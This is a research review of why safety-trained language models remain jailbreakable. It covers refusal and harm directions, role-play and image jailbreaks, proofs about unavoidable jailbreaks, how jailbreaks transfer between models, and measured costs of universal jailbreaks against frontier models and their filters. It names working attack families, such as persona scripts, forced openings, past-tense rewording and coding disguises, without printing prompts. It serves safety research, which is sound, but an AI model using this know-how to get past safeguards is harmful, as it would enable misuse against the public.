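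Translation seems to weaken recognition too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the same refusal direction works across languages, but that in many of them harmful and harmless requests lie too close together at the layer where refusal forms. This looks like a coverage problem, though the paper notes that the model may recognize the harm at an earlier stage. Subtracting the average difference between harmful requests that succeeded and those that were refused made the models refuse nearly all the requests that had succeeded.

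A weak reading can also result from errors in the probe. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), probes for harm were about 90% accurate on test data similar to their training data, but only 60% to 65% accurate on other data. When a probe fails on an unfamiliar jailbreak, the model may still represent the harm in a form the probe never learned to detect.

### Where role play breaks the connection

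Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced the harm signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, so that the difference between their activations would reflect harm more than subject or wording. They then put both into four role-play scripts, such as a military intelligence task. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without a script, depending on the model and test set, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four scripts.

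They measured how much of the signal survived with

(δ · r) / ‖r‖²

where r is the difference between the harmful and harmless versions without role play, and δ is the same difference with it. A score of 1 means that role play left the signal at full strength, and 0 means that nothing remained along the original direction. In the late layers of three models, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request when the jailbreak succeeded, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

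Part of this pattern arises because a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. The scripts put the task, rules and format instructions after the request, so those instructions couldn't weaken the signal at the request. Yet adding them to a script that already had a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 points for adding a persona to the scenario and instructions. The drop at the start of the answer is more informative, because by then the model has processed the whole script.

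The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a short standing instruction to be helpful, which the role-play prompts lacked. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern without that difference.

Adding the lost difference back at the start of the answer restored refusal, to 100% in some settings. The researchers built and tested those changes on the same requests, but related changes also worked on separate ones. With a script that had no persona, cancelling the average effect of the scenario raised refusal by 59.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 74.6 points in Gemma. But changes of this kind also raised refusal of the harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. At least in Gemma, the change seems to have made the model refuse almost anything instead of repairing its response to harm.

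### A jailbreak direction in image-and-text models

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest causal results in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. (These are not the Wei and colleagues who wrote *Jailbroken*.) They studied models that take both images and text, using openly harmful text requests. Adding even a blank image raised the attack success rate on one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 28%. A blank image contains no role to play and no reason to comply, so this looks more like unfamiliar input than override.

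The researchers defined a jailbreak direction d as the average activations of successful jailbreaks minus the average for refused harmful requests. They then measured how far an image moved a request along it:

s = (h with the image − h without the image) · d

where d has length one. To defend the model, they subtracted s · d from its activations whenever the direction accounted for a large enough part of the image's effect. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two public sets of harmful requests, each paired with a related picture and an image of harmful keywords.

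| Change to the activations | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half of the shift removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| All of the shift removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The reverse experiment started with harmful requests that the model had refused. Adding the jailbreak direction turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into successful jailbreaks, depending on how strongly it was added, while a random direction of the same size never did so for more than 1.6%. The prompts and the model's weights stayed the same, so the direction affects whether the model refuses. The researchers ran these controlled tests only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, although removing the shift also lowered attack success on several other models.

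Wei, Li and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the harm but fail to refuse. The interventions alone don't establish this, because the direction runs from refused requests to successful ones. It therefore contains any difference between the two groups, which could be weaker recognition of harm, weaker refusal or both.

The researchers also found that harmful requests remained distinct from harmless ones inside the model even when a jailbreak succeeded. This is better evidence that the model recognizes harmful requests, but the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, so the model may have separated them partly by style. Many harmful answers also contained warnings, which the researchers detected by searching for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical". Their list also included "it is important to note", which appears in many harmless answers.

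### Two reasons a model might ignore what it recognizes

When a model registers the harm and complies anyway, either something outweighed refusal or safety training tied refusal to recognition too narrowly. A simple invented model shows why detecting the harm signal doesn't settle which. Let

log of the odds of refusing = w · s − c

where s is now the strength of the harm signal, w is how strongly safety training has tied refusal to it, and c is the pressure to comply. With s = 5, w = 1 and c = 0.4, the model refuses 99% of the time. An attack can cut this to 50% by raising c to 5, which is override. An unfamiliar input can also cut it to 50% if w is only 0.08 for inputs of that kind, which is poor generalization. The harm signal is 5 in both cases.

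Strengthening the signal would distinguish the two cases. If s rises from 5 to 7, the model refuses 88% of the time in the override case but only 54% in the other case, where the connection is too weak for a stronger signal to help.

Kwon comes closest to running this test, using forced openings on small open-weight models. Forcing Qwen2.5 1.5B to begin its answer agreeably cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harm signal measured in the prompt stayed the same, but the opening couldn't have changed it because it comes after the prompt. Adding the harm direction during the answer then raised refusal to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions. With a weaker opening, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a stronger harm signal. Both results suggest that recognizing harm still makes the model more likely to refuse,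 but that the opening has a stronger effect.

One problem with this reading is that Kwon took the harm direction from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal rather than a harm signal. If they are right, Kwon may have added a refusal signal, and the resulting refusals would be unsurprising. A cleaner experiment would take the direction from the end of the request and add it during several types of jailbreak.

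Kwon's other evidence for override doesn't depend on that direction. In a base model without safety training, Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the forced opening, and harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening's influence therefore comes largely from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. Qi and colleagues' results suggest the same, but they also show that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse despite that tendency.

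Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection through training. Their method, also called HARC, lowers the following quantity on harmful requests:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

p_harm and p_refuse measure how closely the activations match the harm and refusal directions, and m is the level both should reach. On harmless requests, training pushes both down to zero. Training also applies similar terms to the answer, teaches the model ordinary refusals and limits how much harmless answers change. The safety data contained no examples of the attacks used in the tests. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

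| Training | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Coding task | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary refusals | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

Training on ordinary refusals of plain requests was enough to stop most attacks based on rewriting and persuasion. A simple coverage account doesn't predict this, because the training added no examples of those attacks. The override account does, and it also predicts the rise in over-refusal. HARC gave similar or better protection and made over-refusal rarer, so a general increase in caution can't explain its results. Instead, HARC seems to have made refusal depend more closely on harm.

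Neither method did much against coding tasks, and ordinary training made these attacks more effective. The model's internal harm signal was already very weak on these prompts. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only strengthen an existing signal, so they suggest including disguised requests when extracting the directions, which would improve coverage.

So the coding attack seems to work because the model doesn't recognize the harm, while the readable attacks look more like cases where it does, but the connection to refusal is weak or outweighed. We can't yet tell which of those two it is. Pretraining probably supplies some of the recognition. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory LessWrong post about a model family with public training checkpoints, found that harm directions from late pretraining could modestly steer the finished chat model, and that directions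 from after pretraining worked much better. This is roughly what we'd expect if later training connects an existing representation of harm to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how widely that connection applies.

### Why jailbreaks transfer

If a jailbreak exploits the way a model represents text, it should also work on models with similar representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average StrongREJECT score over the ten answers, and counted it as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5.

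To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of the models is

(neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

For example, if two models always have 50 of their 100 neighbours in common, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly compare how the models refuse.

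The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then made models more similar through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals to keep it safe. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. When Qwen2.5 14B was trained to imitate Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the similarity of two other pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. Optimized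 suffixes also transferred better when built on the distilled student instead of the original.

Angell and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks are "not merely" a result of safety training failing to generalize to unfamiliar inputs, and attributed them to a deeper flaw in how models represent text. In the 2026 version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they claim that jailbreaks transfer between models because the models have similar representations, and that this transfer is not "a fragile byproduct of safety training".

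The experiments support the claim that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer, but they don't rule out poor generalization as the cause of the jailbreaks. How safety training generalizes depends on which inputs a model represents as similar. Suppose two models learn to refuse the same plain requests, and both represent persona scripts as quite different from those requests. Refusal will then fail to carry over to persona scripts in both models, so the same scripts will jailbreak both. The shared representations would explain why both models have the same gap, but the gap would still be a failure to generalize.

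Similar models may also have similar safety data, especially within one family, where developers often reuse data and train smaller models on the answers of larger ones. The distillation experiment partly addresses this objection, since it raised transfer between families without copying the teacher's refusals. But the added refusals were all responses to plain requests from AdvBench, so the training gave the student no examples of handling disguised ones. The student may have learned to extend refusal from plain requests to other inputs the way its teacher does. A better test would start with one pretrained model, give copies of it different safety data, and check whether jailbreaks transfer less between copies whose data have different gaps.

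Differences between attack types don't settle the question either. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers, and suggests that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. However, a cipher also fails to transfer when the target model can't read it, as happened with the Base64 attack on GPT-3.5.

Jailbreaks may transfer even between models with dissimilar representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that attacks on the input text transfer readily because all language models read text, while attacks on a model's internal activity transfer only to models with a similar internal geometry. An earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), describes attacks on internal activity that jailbroke one language model but failed on others. The shared use of text would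 help explain why jailbreaks transferred well between some dissimilar pairs of models in Angell and colleagues' study. So would Hu and colleagues' idea that some prompts work on many models because harmful answers often follow them in ordinary text.

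## What the mathematical arguments prove

A proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, while measurements inside a model apply only to the models and attacks that researchers have tested. Several papers offer proofs that jailbreaks are unavoidable or that safety training tends to be shallow. How relevant these proofs are to the coverage account depends on whether real models meet the assumptions and whether the conclusions would change if safety training generalized well.

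### A badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The model is treated as a mixture of P₋, which behaves badly, and P₊, which behaves well, with α as the share of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. (The Greek letters here are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) This is plausible because pretraining text comes from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and the model learns to imitate all of them. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and B(s) is the average score of the model's next sentence after the prompt s.

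The theorem needs α to be above zero, plus two further conditions. After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋'s next sentence must be at most γ, a negative number. P₋ must also stay distinguishable from P₊. However much text P₋ has already produced, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must on average exceed β. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt s with

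B(s) < γ + ε

and a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After the prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as P₋ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so a prompt that is much more likely under P₋ shifts the model towards P₋. Sentences drawn from P₋ multiply these odds by at least e^β each, on a logarithmic average, and some sequence must do at least as well as the average. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of P₋, and after four they are nearly 500 to 1. From then on the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

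This paper's theorem shows only that some prompt can bring the average score close to γ. If γ is −0.2, the model could still write a perfectly good sentence 40% of the time and a terrible one 60% of the time. The bad behaviour becomes almost certain only if γ is close to −1. People often wrongly cite the paper as proof that some prompt can make any behaviour almost certain, a reading encouraged by the abstract's reference to "any behavior that has a finite probability" of appearing.

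A nonzero probability of harmful output isn't enough for the theorem to apply either. If a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, whatever came before, no prompt can raise that rate. In such a model, stretches of mostly harmful text become vanishingly unlikely as they get longer, so a component that keeps misbehaving can't have a fixed share α.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. In their main experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat lost its good behaviour after about three sentences. This is encouraging for the theory, but nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in its place. They also tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from requests for weapons.

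Some common defences barely increase the prompt length that guarantees failure. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, that length grows by log(n)/β sentences. With 100 answers and the same estimates of β, this is less than one extra sentence. A standing instruction to behave well helps more, because the length that guarantees failure grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more to cancel them.

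It is less clear whether the theorem supports the coverage account. Wolf and colleagues describe an effective prompt as out of distribution for P₊ and in distribution for P₋, but this doesn't necessarily mean the safety data failed to cover it, because P₊ is whatever part of the model behaves well and needn't correspond to that data. The formula also fits the override account, in which the prompt makes a competing tendency strong enough to outweigh the safe one. Adding safety examples could lower α or change β, but an effective prompt would still exist unless α reached zero or the two components became indistinguishable.

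In their experiments, they estimated β to be about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in its base model, for both behaviours. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If β rises fivefold, α has to fall from one in a thousand to one in 10¹⁵ to keep the main term, log(1/α)/β, the same.

### More harmful answers than safe ones

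In *Mission Impossible*, Su and colleagues base their argument on the number of possible answers. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that a harmful concept remains harmful under every query. These assumptions rule out the innocent reading of past-tense questions.

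Their first theorem concerns pretraining. If a share h of the training prompts are harmful, the model's average error in imitating the world's answers to those prompts is at most

(average training error + ϱ) / h

with high probability. Here ϱ is a statistical allowance that shrinks as the number of training prompts grows. The proof uses a standard method for bounding how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on training data, then attributes all of the error to the harmful prompts. The conclusion is that a good imitator of its training text will imitate the harmful parts too.

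That conclusion is believable, but the bound gives it little support. Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion distinct prompts, ϱ is about 0.22 by the paper's estimates. The bound then exceeds 1 unless more than a fifth of the prompts are harmful. The researchers cite a figure of 0.2% for the share of harmful documents in Llama 2's training data. They consider this much too low, but the true share would have to be more than 100 times higher for the bound to be informative.

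The second theorem concerns jailbreaks. For a given harmful concept, the model assigns a probability to each of n possible answers, and these n probabilities define a point in a geometric space. The point is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. A small p makes sense because an attacker can repeat a request.

Su and colleagues then make two further assumptions. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove them from the set of possible answers. And by changing the query, the attacker can move the output a distance ε towards the harmful zone. Under these assumptions, the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

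1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a + √(n − 1) · ε))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with the number of harmful answers. γₛ is the greatest factor by which training has concentrated models at any safe point beyond the attacker's reach, compared with models spread evenly over the whole space. The probability refers to a random draw from the models that training might produce, so a value of 99% wouldn't mean that 99% of prompts work.

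The proof's idea comes from research on image classifiers. When there are many harmful answers, nearly all of the space lies in the harmful zone or within ε of it. A model is safe from the attacker only if it lies in the small remaining region, and the theorem bounds the chance that training puts it there.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on γₛ. With 101 possible answers, of which 21 are harmful, and with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the paper's approximation for a implies that the safe region beyond the attacker's reach fills only about 7 millionths of the space. If training spread models evenly, nearly all of them would be open to attack. But the guarantee falls to zero once γₛ reaches about 140,000. It can easily get that large in a space with 100 dimensions, where confining the models to a region half as wide in every dimension multiplies their density by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Safety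 training is meant to concentrate models in safe regions, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about a well-trained model. The researchers acknowledge that it requires models not to be concentrated in an extremely safe area.

The theorem also assumes what the rival accounts try to explain, which is that rewording moves the output by ε. It would apply equally whether the rewording was unfamiliar or added pressure to comply. It does give a reason to look at the set of answers as well as the set of requests. Harmful answers come in many forms, and a safety dataset contains a limited number of safe answers. This is the reasoning behind the paper's altered KL penalty.

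### Directions that lead away from refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, published in May 2026, use calculus on the model's embeddings. They ask whether a small change to a harmful input can push the model towards answering while leaving its reading of the harm the same. They call such a change a refusal-escape direction, and define it as

R = P⊥( Jᵀy )

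Here y is the direction in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing. J describes how small input changes affect those activations, so Jᵀy is the input change that pushes hardest towards answering. P⊥ removes any part of that change that would alter the model's reading of harm. Suppose an input has two coordinates, the push towards answering is (3, 4), and the reading of harm depends only on the first coordinate. Then R is (0, 4), and an attacker can change the second coordinate without altering the reading of harm. If the push were (3, 0), R would be (0, 0) and there would be no escape direction.

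The definition assumes that, near any harmful input, the model's reading of harm depends on a limited set of directions. Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that a small change that preserves the harm can affect refusal only through R. This follows from the definition, because such a change has no component along the part that P⊥ removed. They then apply the chain rule backwards through the network to split R exactly into contributions from each type of component. One contribution comes from the end of the network, where some of the difference between answering and refusing is unrelated to the model's reading of harm.

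Their main theorem is that removing every escape direction can conflict with being useful. Some parts of the network, such as the steps that rescale activations, generally create escape directions that training can't adjust directly. The attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel them, which requires those layers to compute a particular function near harmful inputs. To keep giving good answers, they must also compute a particular function near harmless inputs. If the two functions differ, no setting of the model's parameters satisfies both requirements exactly.

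The proof relies on a property of analytic functions, the very smooth functions that power series can describe. If two of them agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region where both are analytic. For example, a polynomial's values on a short interval determine the whole curve. So if the layers follow E_h exactly near harmful inputs, they must also follow it near harmless ones.

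The theorem rules out only a network that meets both requirements exactly. The function 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 on one interval and exactly 1 on another, but it is about two billionths at x = −1 and about two billionths below 1 at x = 1. A network could similarly come very close to meeting both requirements, and Chen and colleagues accept that weakening the escape directions may be enough in practice. They also don't prove that E_h and E_b differ in every actual model, so they call the trade-off conditional.

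The experiments cover five models and five attacks, with 100 refused prompts and matching jailbreaks for each combination. Each refused prompt's embeddings were moved in a straight line towards those of its jailbreak, and points along the way were tested. In many cases the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path. Most of the push towards answering along the path came from the escape direction.

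This is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers took the model's representation of harm to be whatever affected refusal in the plain prompt. The plain prompt therefore had no escape direction by definition. They then added blank placeholders to match the jailbreak's length, and any effect of those new positions on refusal automatically counted as unrelated to harm. A separate measurement, like the harm direction that Zhao and colleagues took from the end of the request, would make a better test. The researchers also call for more independent measures.

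If escape directions exist as described, refusal depends on more than whether the model recognizes harm. The researchers connect this with competing objectives, since an attacker can influence the model through text outside the harmful request. But safety training with too little variety could leave the same kind of gap by teaching the model to rely on incidental features of the plain prompts it was trained on. The theorem gives some support to the worst-case account because it would apply even if the safety data covered every kind of request, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors would be large enough to produce a jailbreak.

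### Why training may stop at the first few words

The most useful of these results for the coverage account is a proposed explanation of shallow safety alignment. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues start from the tendency of language models to continue text as it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In the strict form of this property, the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once an answer is far enough along. Formally, for any ε > 0, there is a position after which the model always gives the next token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε.

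Training changes a model by following gradients, which measure how much its predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. A model turns a list of scores into probabilities, and when one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the scores barely matter. Lyu and colleagues prove that at these later positions

size of the gradient of the predictions < C · √(2ε)

where C limits how quickly the scores can change with the parameters. The proof shows that the squared sensitivity of the probabilities to the scores is at most 1 − p², where p is the probability of the next token. Since p is above 1 − ε, this is less than 2ε.

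The table gives the factor √(2ε) for several probabilities. The last column gives 1 − p, which is how strongly ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the score of the correct token.

| Probability of the next token | Gradient factor at most | Push on the correct token's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

At 0.99 the factor is at most about 0.14, so later tokens can have only a limited effect on training. At 0.5 the bound is 1, which adds no restriction because the factor can't exceed 1 for any set of probabilities.

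The measured probabilities don't meet the theorem's assumption. Lyu and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B the 256 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' data, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a "soft" version of their assumption, since ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing. That is reasonable, but the proof needs the strict version. With an average probability of 0.5, the average push on later tokens is still half of its maximum, and an answer has many more later tokens than early ones.

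The full theorem extends the result from one training step to many, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It shows that each step leaves the later predictions nearly as certain as before, so the next step also changes them little. But it requires the steps to be small enough that training moves the model only a limited distance in total, and this restriction is part of the reason the later predictions stay close to the base model's. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

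The mechanism is still plausible in a weaker form, and it helps explain why recovery examples work. Suppose a base model that has begun a harmful answer would switch to a refusal only once in 10,000 times. A recovery example trains that switch, so the push on the first refusal token is 0.9999, almost the maximum. Later words of an ordinary refusal get a smaller push because the model already assigns them high probability, and training on them would only make it better at finishing refusals it had already begun. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage placed partway through a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful.

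This mechanism connects the coverage and override accounts, which often appear as rival explanations in the rest of the evidence. According to the override account, many jailbreaks work because the model tends to continue text. In this mechanism, the same tendency also acts during training, where the model completes refusals so readily that it has less to learn from anything after the opening. Safety training is therefore narrow, and an attacker can exploit this by starting a harmful answer, which the model then tends to continue. If this is right, neither account alone explains why a forced opening works, because the tendency to continue text helped create the gap in coverage.

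The proof also suggests that the amount of data matters less than where the data differ from the model's predictions. In direct preference optimization, the training data include harmful answers as the rejected examples. Under strict consistency, the later words of those answers would still have little effect on training. The coverage account therefore needs to cover whether the model learned anything from an example, as well as whether the safety data contained it. But the proof applies to gaps within answers, and doesn't explain why refusal fails on a past-tense question or a request split across images.

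### Existence and cost

A proof that some harmful prompt exists doesn't establish how hard it is to find. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible prompts of 50 tokens. The proof would hold even if only one of them worked, and blind search would have practically no chance of finding it. It would also hold if one in 1,000 worked, in which case a simple script would find one in a few minutes.

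Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing how much effort a jailbreak takes. They prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ succeed, provided the evidence separating P₋ from P₊ doesn't vary too much from sentence to sentence. With their estimates for Llama, a prompt of roughly 5 to 40 sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time. But the attacker needs a source of sentences from P₋. The researchers made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they were attacking, which outsiders can't do if the model is private. Sentences from a different model might also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

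In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) search for jailbreaks by generating many candidates and keeping the best. They prove that this attack approaches an optimal jailbreak as computing power increases. The proof only describes the limit, so their evidence that the attack is practical comes from experiments, where it ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier attacks that optimize a suffix.

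Experiments also provide the best evidence that many failures take little effort to find. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's first past-tense rewording worked on more than half of requests to GPT-4o, with no search against that model. The theorems don't predict this result, or that the same change would work much less well on Llama 3 8B. A proof that at least one failure always remains therefore doesn't support or contradict the coverage account's claims about such differences.

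The same distinction applies to defences. Better safety data might cut an attacker's chance of success per try from one in 100 to one in a billion, but an existence theorem would still hold, since it requires only a chance above zero. Hu and colleagues' 2Mε bound has the opposite limitation, because it covers only average risk. Developers need to know how much effort it takes to find a prompt that works, and so far they can learn that only by attacking the model.

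## How deployed models hold up under attack

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model on its own, but a commercial model is only one part of a larger system. Separate models, called input and output classifiers, screen each request and answer. Some developers also monitor the model's reasoning or internal activity, and can ban accounts that keep sending harmful requests. A jailbreak has to get past all of these. When a jailbreak fails, outsiders often can't tell which part stopped it, so the failure may be weak evidence about how well the model's own refusals generalize.

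### What it costs to break a frontier model

The clearest comparison comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked flagship models from four companies with combinations of their 67 known techniques. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

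The test used 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 more written by an experienced attacker. To count, a combination had to succeed on half of 8 requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
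| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

The widely quoted $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks that random search found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of Grok's 63 may be minor variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a first jailbreak would cost someone who screens each combination on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The estimate is roughly

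(price per attempt) × (combinations tried before one works) × (attempts per combination)

with a correction for near-duplicates. On this measure Gemini no longer breaks for under $300, though a few hundred dollars would hardly put off a serious attacker. Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The expert's results fit poorly with the worst-case account. The expert didn't tune the 500 combinations to any model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist.

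The results for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit for attackers who use the same method. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below 3 in 1,000. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so even if only one in 10,000 worked, there would be over 10,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to their target, which have beaten several published defences.

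The automated judge's errors probably made the counts for Grok and Gemini too low. The judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers confirmed and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successful. If those rates held throughout, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. But the judge probably missed few successes against Claude and GPT, because reviewers read 200 responses from slightly older Claude and GPT models and confirmed no jailbreaks.

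### Changes since 2025

Claude and GPT models have not always resisted attacks this well. In late 2025, the FAR.AI newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By then, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that the expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

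In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies (2025) said that increase was from 10 minutes to 7 hours and attributed it to engineering effort. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. This agrees with the mixed evidence on scale from earlier experiments.

For newer models, the best figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates aren't comparable to FAR.AI's counts, because a jailbreak that works once is much easier to find than a universal one. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance would give an attacker even odds of success within 24 attempts. Account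 bans could help by limiting an attacker's attempts.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest in late November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With so many attempts, people broke even the hardest model fairly often.

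Grok may have improved a lot since FAR.AI's test. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16 and Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated but apparently later page, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93. Claude Sonnet 5's score also rose, from 93 to 98, so F5 may have changed the test. If most of Grok's improvement is real, its earlier weakness was probably due more to a lack of effort than to a limit of the technology. The scores don't show whether the developer improved the model's training or added filters.

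### How much the filters contribute

In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues also sent each system plain harmful requests, ten times each, and recorded how often the provider blocked them before the model wrote anything. The table shows averages across their two sets of requests.

| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
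| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosive | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's provider blocked nearly every plain request about biology and almost none in the other areas, and Gemini had universal jailbreaks in every area except biology. Grok shows a similar pattern. Since the attacks and the model were the same across areas, the provider's filter is a likely reason for the difference. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because developers may also have put more safety training into biology. A partial filter didn't seem to help much. Grok's provider blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest area in which to find a first Grok jailbreak.

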